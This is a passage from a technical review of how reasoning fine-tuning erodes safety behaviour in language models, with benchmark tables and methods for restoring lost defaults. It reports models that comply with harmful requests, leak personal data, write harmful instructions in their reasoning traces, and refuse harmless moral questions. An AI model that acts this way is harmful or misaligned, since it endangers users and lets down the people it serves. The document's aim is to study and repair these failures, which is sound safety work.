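| Instruction following (IFEval) | 64.2% | 35.6% | 58.2% | 68.4% |

Response length moved in the opposite direction, rising on MATH500 from 1,100 tokens to 22,700 at step 20, then falling to 5,300 by the end. The model seems to have learned to write long responses before it learned to use the extra text. If responses are still getting shorter as accuracy rises, training is probably unfinished.

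This complicates the advice to train briefly at a low learning rate. After one pass, the model scored 54.3% on instruction following with a learning rate of 0.00005 but only 40.5% with 0.00001, and a second pass at the lower rate barely helped. Joshi and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models on other kinds of data, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But a short run on long traces at a low learning rate could end before the score recovers, and a developer who tests only the last checkpoint would mistake a temporary loss for a lasting one.

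Repetition also helped. With the same number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 48.0% for one pass through 20,000. But in Sheikh's experiments, repeated solutions made reasoning easier to disturb.

Recovery is not guaranteed. Instruction following ended below its starting point in InternLM2.5-20B (51.1% to 46.9%) and Granite-4.1-8B (55.2% to 42.3%), and Qwen3-1.7B gained little from the training on any test.

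Refusals showed no sign of recovering in Qwen3-14B-Base. Its final rate of compliance with harmful requests was 53.7%, above its average of 44.8% over the training checkpoints. Longer training may therefore restore instruction following while leaving the model willing to help with harmful requests.

### Six kinds of safety behaviour

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with reasoning models from the same families. They tested the models on refusal of harmful requests, toxic language, stereotyping, moral judgement, privacy and how they handled questions about events after their training data ended.

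The safety score on harmful requests fell from 80% to 20%. This test compared the instruction-tuned models only with models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so it can't show which training method preserves refusals best.

On the other tests, Kini and colleagues compared three groups of reasoning models with the average of all the original models. The table instead compares each group with its own originals, recalculated from the paper's results for individual models. In the toxicity test, the models continued offensive text after being told to avoid toxic content. Scores run from 0 to 100.

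| Reasoning models | Toxicity score | Harmless moral questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| SFT (three s1.1 models) | 18.7 → 40.9 | 0.5% → 82.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (three models) | 6.8 → 20.9 | 0% → 15.8% |
| Distillation (four R1-Distill models) | 15.6 → 13.8 | 0.7% → 32.0% |

The group labels are misleading. The s1.1 models also learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, so they are distilled models, though trained on far fewer examples. In the reinforcement learning group, DeepScaleR-1.5B started from an R1-Distill model, and its toxicity scores are almost the same as that model's. The comparison shows that finished reasoning models often behave less safely, but it gives little evidence about which training method causes this.

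Some averages also depend on a single model. Kini and colleagues report that reinforcement learning increased stereotyping most, to an average of 14.4% on neutral prompts, but the rate was 43.0% for DeepScaleR-1.5B and 0% and 0.2% for the other two models.

The refusal figures probably include formatting failures. The smallest s1.1 model "refused" every short moral question, but refused none after seeing five worked examples. Without the examples, it probably failed to give the required verdict of "wrong" or "not wrong" rather than objecting to every question.

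The s1.1 models protected personal data less well than the original models, but the R1-Distill models protected it better. Given three examples of an assistant declining to reveal personal data, the original models still leaked it 22% of the time, compared with 83% for the s1.1 models and 5% for the R1-Distill models.

Kini and colleagues recommend reporting the KL divergence on safety prompts as a warning sign, because the models that had moved furthest tended to have the largest losses. For a reasoning model, this number needs some care. If *z* is the reasoning trace and *y* the answer, the divergence of the tuned model from the original has two parts:

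$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(z \mid x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\,\|\,\pi_0(y \mid x, z)\big)\Big]$$

The first part, which covers the trace, grows with the trace's length, so a model that has learned to reason at length will have a large total even if its answers are as safe as before. The second part covers only the answer and is more useful as a warning. It can still miss a trace that leads the model to a harmful answer, because the original model might give the same answer after reading that trace.

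### Competition between reasoning and refusal

Reasoning can weaken refusals even without further training. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) call the general problem reasoning-induced misalignment. They gave the HEx-PHI requests to hybrid models and counted responses that scored 3 or more as misaligned, a stricter standard than Ren and colleagues used.

| Model | Misaligned, thinking on | Misaligned, thinking off |
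|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.9% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.7% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14.1% | 7.4% |

A change in the default reasoning pattern can therefore make a model more or less safe by itself. If Qwen3-32B switched from never thinking about harmful requests to thinking about half of them, its misalignment rate would rise from 7.6% to about 15.4%, even if its behaviour within each mode stayed the same.

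Qwen3-4B's activations separated harmful requests from harmless ones with thinking on or off, which suggests that the model still recognises harm when it thinks. With thinking off, the activations also separated requests the model would refuse from those it would carry out, especially around the empty thinking block, but with thinking on, these two groups overlapped throughout the reasoning. Some attention heads focused on the empty block when the model refused, and disabling them weakened the refusal signal more than disabling random heads did.

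Yan and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models from four families, including Qwen3, Phi-3.5 and Mistral. Training on grade-school mathematics raised the misalignment rate by about 5 points on average. Training on a task that used the same text but required only copying barely changed the rate (−0.05 points).

They attributed the harm to what they call effort-minimising patterns: looking for reasons to confirm a first answer, relying on familiar shortcuts and following only part of an instruction. GPT-4o-mini rewrote long mathematics traces in two ways, one adding these patterns and the other removing them. Traces with the patterns increased misalignment in all eight models, by 22 points in Qwen3-4B. Traces without them reduced it in five models, but misalignment in Mixtral-8x7B still rose by 29 points. The two sets were similar in length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

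The proposed mechanism is that safety behaviour and reasoning compete for the same neurons. The researchers identified neurons that were especially active during refusals and set their activity to zero. This raised misalignment by 13.3 points and lowered mathematics accuracy by 18.2 points. Doing the same to random neurons lowered misalignment by 2.2 points and accuracy by 7.3 points.

In ordinary forgetting, new training damages an old behaviour because the data contains nothing to preserve it, and the subject of the training hardly matters. If reasoning and refusal compete, learning to reason itself weakens refusal, so the same amount of unrelated training should do less harm. Yan and colleagues still regard the result as a form of catastrophic forgetting, so the disagreement is only about its cause.

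The copying experiment supports the competition explanation, but copying is easy and may have changed the weights less than learning mathematics did. The neuron experiment has a similar weakness, because neurons that matter for refusals may matter for many other tasks. A stronger test would compare training on reasoning with training on an equally difficult task that involves no reasoning, where both change the weights by the same amount.

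Yan and colleagues also propose a score for this competition, called the reciprocal activation shift:

$$\mathrm{RAS} = \frac{2sm}{s + m}$$

Here *s* measures how much the refusal neurons' activity falls on safety prompts and *m* how much it rises on mathematics, so the score is high only when both changes are large. Across four models, the score's correlation with the rise in misalignment averaged 0.65, compared with 0.23 for KL divergence. The score's correlation was only 0.30 in one model, and KL divergence had a stronger correlation in another, so the score can't replace a direct test of refusals.

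### The safety tax

The obvious remedy is to train the model on safety after it has learned to reason. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that this restores safe behaviour but lowers reasoning ability, and named the cost after a tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it through the model's reasoning performance *J*:

$$\text{tax} = \max\big(0,\; J(\text{before safety training}) - J(\text{after safety training})\big)$$

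Suppose reasoning training raises a model's mathematics score from 60% to 80%, and safety training then lowers it to 74%. The tax is the 6 points lost in safety training, and the model keeps 14 of the 20 points it gained. Both figures are worth reporting because a developer may accept the tax if most of the gain remains.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the loss of ability from safety training as inevitable. It notes that *Safety Tax* compared two safety data sets, and the one that made the model safer also reduced its ability more. Two data sets are too few to establish a general rule, and later work has tried to reduce the loss by changing both the examples and the training.

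Safety examples can include reasoning, since bare refusals could cause reasoning-trace collapse. Data sets such as SafeChain and STAR-1 do this with reasoning and safe responses from larger models. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), earlier work found that shorter safety reasoning gives a better trade-off.

*ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model write these examples itself. It steers a frozen copy of the reasoning model towards refusing harmful requests, records the reasoning and trains the model on the results. *ThinkSafe* argues that even a teacher of similar size writes differently from the student, so learning from the teacher changes the student more than necessary. Generating the data only once saves computing, but Chen and colleagues found that a fixed set of a model's own answers protected earlier abilities poorly,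 so it makes sense to keep this stage short.

*SAVeR²* uses reinforcement learning instead. It first trains the model to reason about safety with a short round of SFT, then selects examples of moderate difficulty, and finally rewards responses that pass automatic checks. Another method, RPSA, keeps the parameters that matter most for reasoning frozen during safety training. If Yan and colleagues are right that reasoning and refusal share neurons, freezing these parameters could also make refusals harder to restore.

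Turning off thinking when a filter flags a request as suspicious needs no training. On Qwen3-32B, turning off thinking cut misalignment from 23.1% to 7.6%, but it also cut mathematics accuracy from 42.9% to 11.7%. The loss of accuracy on harmless questions depends on how often the filter flags them. If it wrongly flagged 2% of mathematics problems, average mathematics accuracy would fall by about 0.6 percentage points.

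### Mixing safety examples into reasoning data

A developer can also try to preserve safety behaviour by including safety examples in the reasoning data from the start. There is no established ratio, and the proportion of safety examples can be a poor guide to their influence. Suppose a developer adds 100 refusals of 50 tokens each to 1,000 reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens each. Refusals make up 9% of the examples but only 0.05% of the tokens. If the training software averages the loss over all tokens in a batch, the refusals will have very little influence. Averaging the loss within each example first, or including more refusals, would give them more weight.

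The mixture should also include helpful answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Otherwise the model could reduce its loss by refusing anything that contains an alarming word. The original model is a good source of responses to both kinds of request. If the new pattern should apply to every response, these examples will need reasoning too.

A reasonable way to choose the share of training tokens devoted to safety is to compare short runs at, say, 2%, 5% and 10%. The best choice is the smallest share that keeps refusal rates on both harmful and harmless requests within their limits. A larger share may reduce reasoning accuracy for no benefit. The developer can also edit the reasoning traces to remove effort-minimising patterns, and inoculation prompting might help confine long reasoning to prompts that ask for it.

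### What to test before release

A developer often has no published baseline to rely on. According to Kini and colleagues, the technical reports for Qwen3, DeepScaleR and s1 covered none of their six kinds of safety behaviour. The original and tuned models should therefore take the same tests:

1. **Harmful requests.** Include plain requests, disguised ones and prompts that tell the model to ignore its rules. Test a hybrid model in both modes, and report partial compliance as well as full compliance.
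2. **Harmless requests.** Include ordinary questions, moral judgements and requests that only sound dangerous. Count formatting failures separately from refusals.
3. **The reasoning trace.** Ren and colleagues scored only the text after the thinking block, and Kini and colleagues also judged only final answers. A model can refuse in its answer after writing harmful instructions in its reasoning, which matters if users can read the trace.
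4. **Other safety behaviour.** Check toxic language, stereotyping, privacy and whether the model admits that it doesn't know about recent events. Report each result separately.
5. **Reasoning accuracy before and after any safety training.** This measures the safety tax. Record the valid reasoning rate as well.
6. **Several checkpoints.** Instruction following and refusals can move in opposite directions late in training, so the checkpoint with the best reasoning score may not be the one to release.

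## Restoring a default after it has been lost

A developer whose tuned model fails these tests usually still has the original model, which retains the lost behaviour. The task is to combine that behaviour with the new pattern. The methods range in compute from those that need no training to one that trains the tuned model again, with the original as its teacher.

### Serving both models

The developer can send ordinary requests to the original model and only the hard ones to the tuned model. The original model keeps its old default and ability on the requests it handles, and the tuned model keeps the new pattern intact.

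After LoRA training, a server can provide both the default behaviour and the new reasoning pattern from one copy of the original weights, because it can add the trained matrices (the adapter) for one request and leave them out for the next. After full fine-tuning, the server has to hold two complete models to provide both. At two bytes per parameter, a second model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 GB of memory, while a small adapter takes well under 1 GB.

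Either the user or a program has to choose the model for each request. Users choose for themselves between Qwen's separate Instruct and Thinking models, for example, while a program can choose by estimating how hard the question is. Neither approach helps when a single request needs both models, such as a competition problem with strict formatting rules.

### Interpolating between the weights

Weight interpolation produces a single model whose weights lie between the original's, $\theta_0$, and the tuned model's, $\theta_1$:

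$$\theta_\lambda = (1 - \lambda)\,\theta_0 + \lambda\,\theta_1 = \theta_0 + \lambda\,(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

If tuning raised a weight from 0.20 to 0.30, scaling that change by *λ* = 0.4 sets the weight to 0.24. For a LoRA model, this means multiplying the added product *BA* by *λ*. The resulting model takes no more compute to run than the original or the tuned model, so the main extra work is testing several values of *λ*.

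*Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) interpolates between the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-4B. The table gives accuracy and average tokens per response on competition mathematics (AIME 2025) and instruction following (IFEval). The last column is the share of IFEval responses that contain the marker that closes a thinking block.

| *λ* | AIME 2025 | IFEval | Closing marker |
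|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Instruct) | 46.6%, 15,100 | 83.5%, 1,170 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 52.2%, 16,800 | 79.7%, 4,930 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 55.8%, 12,400 | 70.2%, 6,490 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 62.5%, 11,200 | 68.8%, 2,930 | 69.9% |
| 0.6 | 71.0%, 12,700 | 85.9%, 1,450 | 99.6% |
| 0.8 | 80.5%, 17,600 | 86.9%, 1,560 | 99.9% |
| 1 (Thinking) | 80.4%, 22,800 | 86.6%, 2,090 | 100% |

At *λ* = 0.8, the model matched the Thinking model's accuracy on AIME with 23% fewer tokens. However, it did not regain the old default, because it still generated reasoning before almost every answer.

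The closing marker disappears at lower values of *λ*, but this doesn't show that the default has been restored. Wu, Yang and colleagues describe these models as hardly ever reasoning explicitly. On IFEval, however, the model with *λ* = 0.4 wrote more than five times as much as the Instruct model and followed instructions less well. In one example, a user asked it to pick one of three phrases. It wrote a long paragraph of deliberation beginning with "Hmm", then the wrong marker, then its answer. At least some of these models' responses therefore contain reasoning that a program can't separate from the answer.

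The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B kept its default better. At *λ* = 0.4, its IFEval responses averaged 1,027 tokens, compared with 798 for the Instruct model, and its accuracy was slightly higher. It also gained 10 of the 13 points separating the Instruct and Thinking models on graduate science questions, but only 7 of the 23 on AIME.

Interpolation doesn't teach a model to match its reasoning to the question. At *λ* = 0.6, the larger model wrote a closing marker in 48% of its AIME responses and 74% of its IFEval responses, although AIME is much harder. *QA-Merging* (2026) aims to build a merged model that chooses long or short reasoning for each question.

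A developer can also restore only some of the weights. In the 4-billion-parameter model with *λ* = 0.8, restoring the Instruct model's feed-forward weights cut the share of AIME responses with a closing marker from almost 100% to 0.7%. Restoring its attention weights left the share unchanged but lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 71.5%.

### Merging a short reasoner with a long one

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Efficient Long-to-Short LLM Reasoning with Model Merging*, tested more elaborate ways of combining weights. They merged Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which reasons briefly, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek trained from it and which reasons at length. TIES-Merging keeps only the largest weight changes and picks one direction where they conflict. Sens-Merging uses a small set of example answers to decide how much each part of each model should count. Accuracy and the change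 in length are averages over six mathematics tests.

| Model | Accuracy | Change in length | Tokens, GSM8K | Reflective responses, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoner | 32.8% | – | 130 | almost none |
| Long reasoner | 54.5% | – | 1,062 | 98.3% |
| Plain average | 48.6% | −34.6% | 636 | 27.3% |
| TIES-Merging | 54.8% | −53.0% | 552 | 19.2% |
| Sens-Merging | 56.4% | −49.8% | 601 | 50.2% |

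After TIES-Merging, about four in five GSM8K responses contained no reflection, so much of the old default had returned on easy questions. The responses were still four times as long as the short reasoner's, but the short reasoner's prompt included worked examples, which may have kept its answers brief.

The accuracy comparison is biased towards the merged models. The long reasoner could write at most 10,000 tokens and scored 23.3% on AIME 2024, whereas Kim and colleagues measured 54.8% for the same model. Its responses averaged 8,675 tokens, so many probably reached the limit. Merged models that write less would have fewer answers cut off, so merging probably weakens the new pattern on hard problems more than the table shows.

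The results were worse at other sizes. With 14 billion parameters, TIES-Merging shortened responses by only 8.7% and lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 26.7%. With 32 billion, it shortened them by 27.9% and lowered accuracy from 60.0% to 43.3%. With 1.5 billion, a plain average of the two models scored 26.6% on GSM8K, although each model scored about 76% by itself.

That collapse is hard to reconcile with *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026), which argues that interpolating between two models trained from the same ancestor gives a loss at most slightly above the worse model's. Averaging QwQ and R1-Distill, two 32-billion-parameter long-reasoning models that share the ancestor Qwen2.5-32B, also lowered GSM8K accuracy from about 96% to 47.7%.

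Xia (2026), in *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs*, reports that a merged model's outputs don't change in proportion to *λ*, and gives each layer its own *λ*. A merged model with 7 billion parameters scored 90.2% on MATH500, compared with 84.0% for an earlier layer-by-layer method. One with 1.5 billion gave responses 92.6% shorter than the long reasoner's, so little of the long reasoning pattern probably remains.

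Interpolation is worth trying first because it takes little compute, but accuracy is a poor guide to choosing *λ*. Wu, Yao and colleagues found that changing their merging coefficient by 0.1 moved average accuracy by only about 0.5 to 1 point. In Qwen3-4B, a 0.1 change in *λ* raised the share of IFEval responses with a closing marker from 1.6% to 69.9%. A developer should measure response length and reflection at every step, and use steps smaller than 0.1 where either measure changes quickly.

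### Giving the tuned model's answer to the original

SFT-as-context, which Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, introduced, uses both models on every request:

1. The tuned model answers the request.
2. A program removes any thinking block from the answer.
3. The original model receives the request, the tuned model's answer and an instruction to keep that answer unless it contains an error or breaks a requirement.
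4. The user sees the original model's response.

The method needs no training or access to the weights. Tang, Hua and colleagues tested it on 11 benchmarks, using 19 pairs of original and tuned models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Eight of the tuned models specialised in mathematics, eight in coding and three in estimating the nutritional content of meals.

| Test | Original | Tuned | SFT-as-context |
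|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 11.3% | 56.0% | 53.8% |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 20.1% | 55.5% | 53.4% |
| Instruction following, mathematics models | 71.3% | 52.7% | 69.8% |
| Instruction following, coding models | 75.0% | 45.1% | 74.8% |
| Recognising requests that aren't about food, nutrition models | 98.8% | 22.6% | 98.0% |
| Correct mathematics in the required format (MathIF) | 21.1% | 15.1% | 30.7% |

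On average, general ability stayed within 2.2 points of the original model's, and the method kept 92% of the gains from fine-tuning. The last row shows its main advantage over serving the two models separately. A router that always picked the better of their responses would have scored 27.2% on MathIF, because often neither response was both correct and in the right format.

The method restores old abilities and makes the visible answer brief, but the tuned model still reasons at length on every request. For mathematics and coding models, the second response added at most 13% to the tokens generated by the tuned model, an overhead that Tang, Hua and colleagues call modest. The overhead can be much larger compared with running the original model alone. On simple questions about a short passage, the tuned coding models wrote 10,799 tokens on average, after which the original model answered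 in 8. The user also has to wait for both responses, and the server must hold both models. A developer who wants brief reasoning back to save money would do better to send easy requests straight to the original model and use both models only for the rest.

SFT-as-context is also a poor way to restore refusals. In a separate test, Tang, Hua and colleagues used seven models deliberately altered to stop refusing. The original models complied with 17% of harmful requests and the altered ones with 71%. When the original models saw the altered models' answers first, they complied with 62%. Ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals less than this deliberate alteration, but it would still be safer to let the original model decide whether to refuse before it sees another model's answer.

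### Adding a small corrective network

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, leave the tuned model's weights alone and attach a small side network that corrects its output. If *h* is the tuned model's final internal state at a token, the repaired state is

$$h' = h + g(x)\,s$$

where *s* is the side network's correction and *g*(*x*) is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt. The gate learns to be near 1 on general prompts, so that the correction applies, and near 0 on prompts from the new task, so that the tuned model behaves as before.

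Training a side network takes labelled examples of general tasks. To avoid repeating this training for every damaged model, HyperRepair trains a second network, a hypernetwork, to generate the side network's weights. HyperRepair first trains side networks for several tuned versions of one base model. The hypernetwork learns from these to predict a repair from a tuned model's "fingerprint", which records how its activations differ from the base model's on 150 general prompts. The hypernetwork can then repair a new model in a single pass, without examples from that model's task.

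The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with LoRA adapters for 12 tasks such as classifying legal clauses and answering questions about a passage. In the main test, the hypernetwork learned from nine tasks and repaired models tuned on the other three. The repaired models reached 93.4% of the base models' average score on 15 general benchmarks and kept 99.5% of their score on the new tasks. The side network adds about 0.13% to the parameter count but must run for every token.

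The damaged models already scored about 82% of the base models' average before repair, so by raising this to 93.4%, HyperRepair recovered only about 62% of what they had lost. It did much worse on the three benchmarks that require written solutions or code, where the repaired models reached about 65% of the base models' average. On some multiple-choice tests, the repaired models scored higher than the base models (65.4% compared with 51.4% in one case), so the side network seems to have learned new skills from its labelled examples as well as recovering old ones.

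HyperRepair restores part of the old ability with almost no loss of performance on the new task, but nobody has shown that it restores a default way of reasoning. The side network learns from correct answers, which may differ from what the original model would have written. The gate may also be less accurate at separating easy sums from hard problems than at separating legal clauses from general questions. A developer with one damaged model could skip the hypernetwork and train a side network directly on the original model's brief responses.

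### Using the original model as a teacher

The remaining option is to train the default back into the weights. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, the tuned model writes a response and the original model scores every token of it. The penalty for token $y_t$ is

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the tuned model and $\pi_0$ the original. Suppose the tuned model has just solved a simple sum and continues with "Wait", to which it gives a probability of 0.6 and the original gives 0.01. The penalty is 4.1. As with self-distillation, tokens on which the two models agree have no penalty.

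The experiment began with Qwen3-8B, which Thinking Machines trained on its internal documents to make a company assistant. One version learned from documents alone. Another learned from 70% documents and 30% chat responses that Qwen3-8B had written beforehand, and the researchers then repaired this version with the original Qwen3-8B as teacher. Thinking Machines' results were:

| Model | Questions about the documents | Instruction following |
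|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents | 36% | 79% |
| 70% documents, then repaired | 41% | 83% |

The repair recovered 4 of the 6 points of instruction following that the second version had lost, and knowledge of the documents rose as well. But most of the protection came from the chat responses mixed in earlier. The results don't include a repair of the version that fell to 45%, so they are weak evidence about how well the method works on a badly damaged model.

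This method can restore both the default and the ability, because the tuned model learns to respond as the original would. But it can also remove the new pattern. In the toy calculation about easy and hard questions, distilling on easy questions alone would change only *b*, which affects every question. Lowering *b* from 0 to −3 would bring the rate of long reasoning on easy questions back to 5%, but would also cut the rate on hard questions from 95% to 50%. Thinking Machines may have avoided this problem because knowledge of company documents doesn't conflict with a way of responding.

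A second teacher, a frozen copy of the tuned model, could protect the new pattern by scoring responses to hard questions while the original model scores responses to ordinary ones. NVIDIA used a similar method on a much larger scale to train Nemotron 3 Ultra, with more than ten specialised teachers, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). Nobody appears to have tested whether the two-teacher version can restore a lost reasoning default.

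Distillation takes more compute than the other repairs because the tuned model has to generate new text throughout training. Thinking Machines notes that the teacher can score any part of a response, so the responses needn't be complete. This helps when the lost default is brief reasoning, because the first few hundred tokens usually show whether the model has begun to reason at length.

Before paying for distillation, a developer should compare its cost with that of redoing the first training run. If that run used only a thousand examples, it may be cheaper to repeat it from the original model with a lower learning rate and some of that model's own brief answers in the data. Distillation makes more sense when the first run was long or expensive, or when someone else did the training and didn't release the data.
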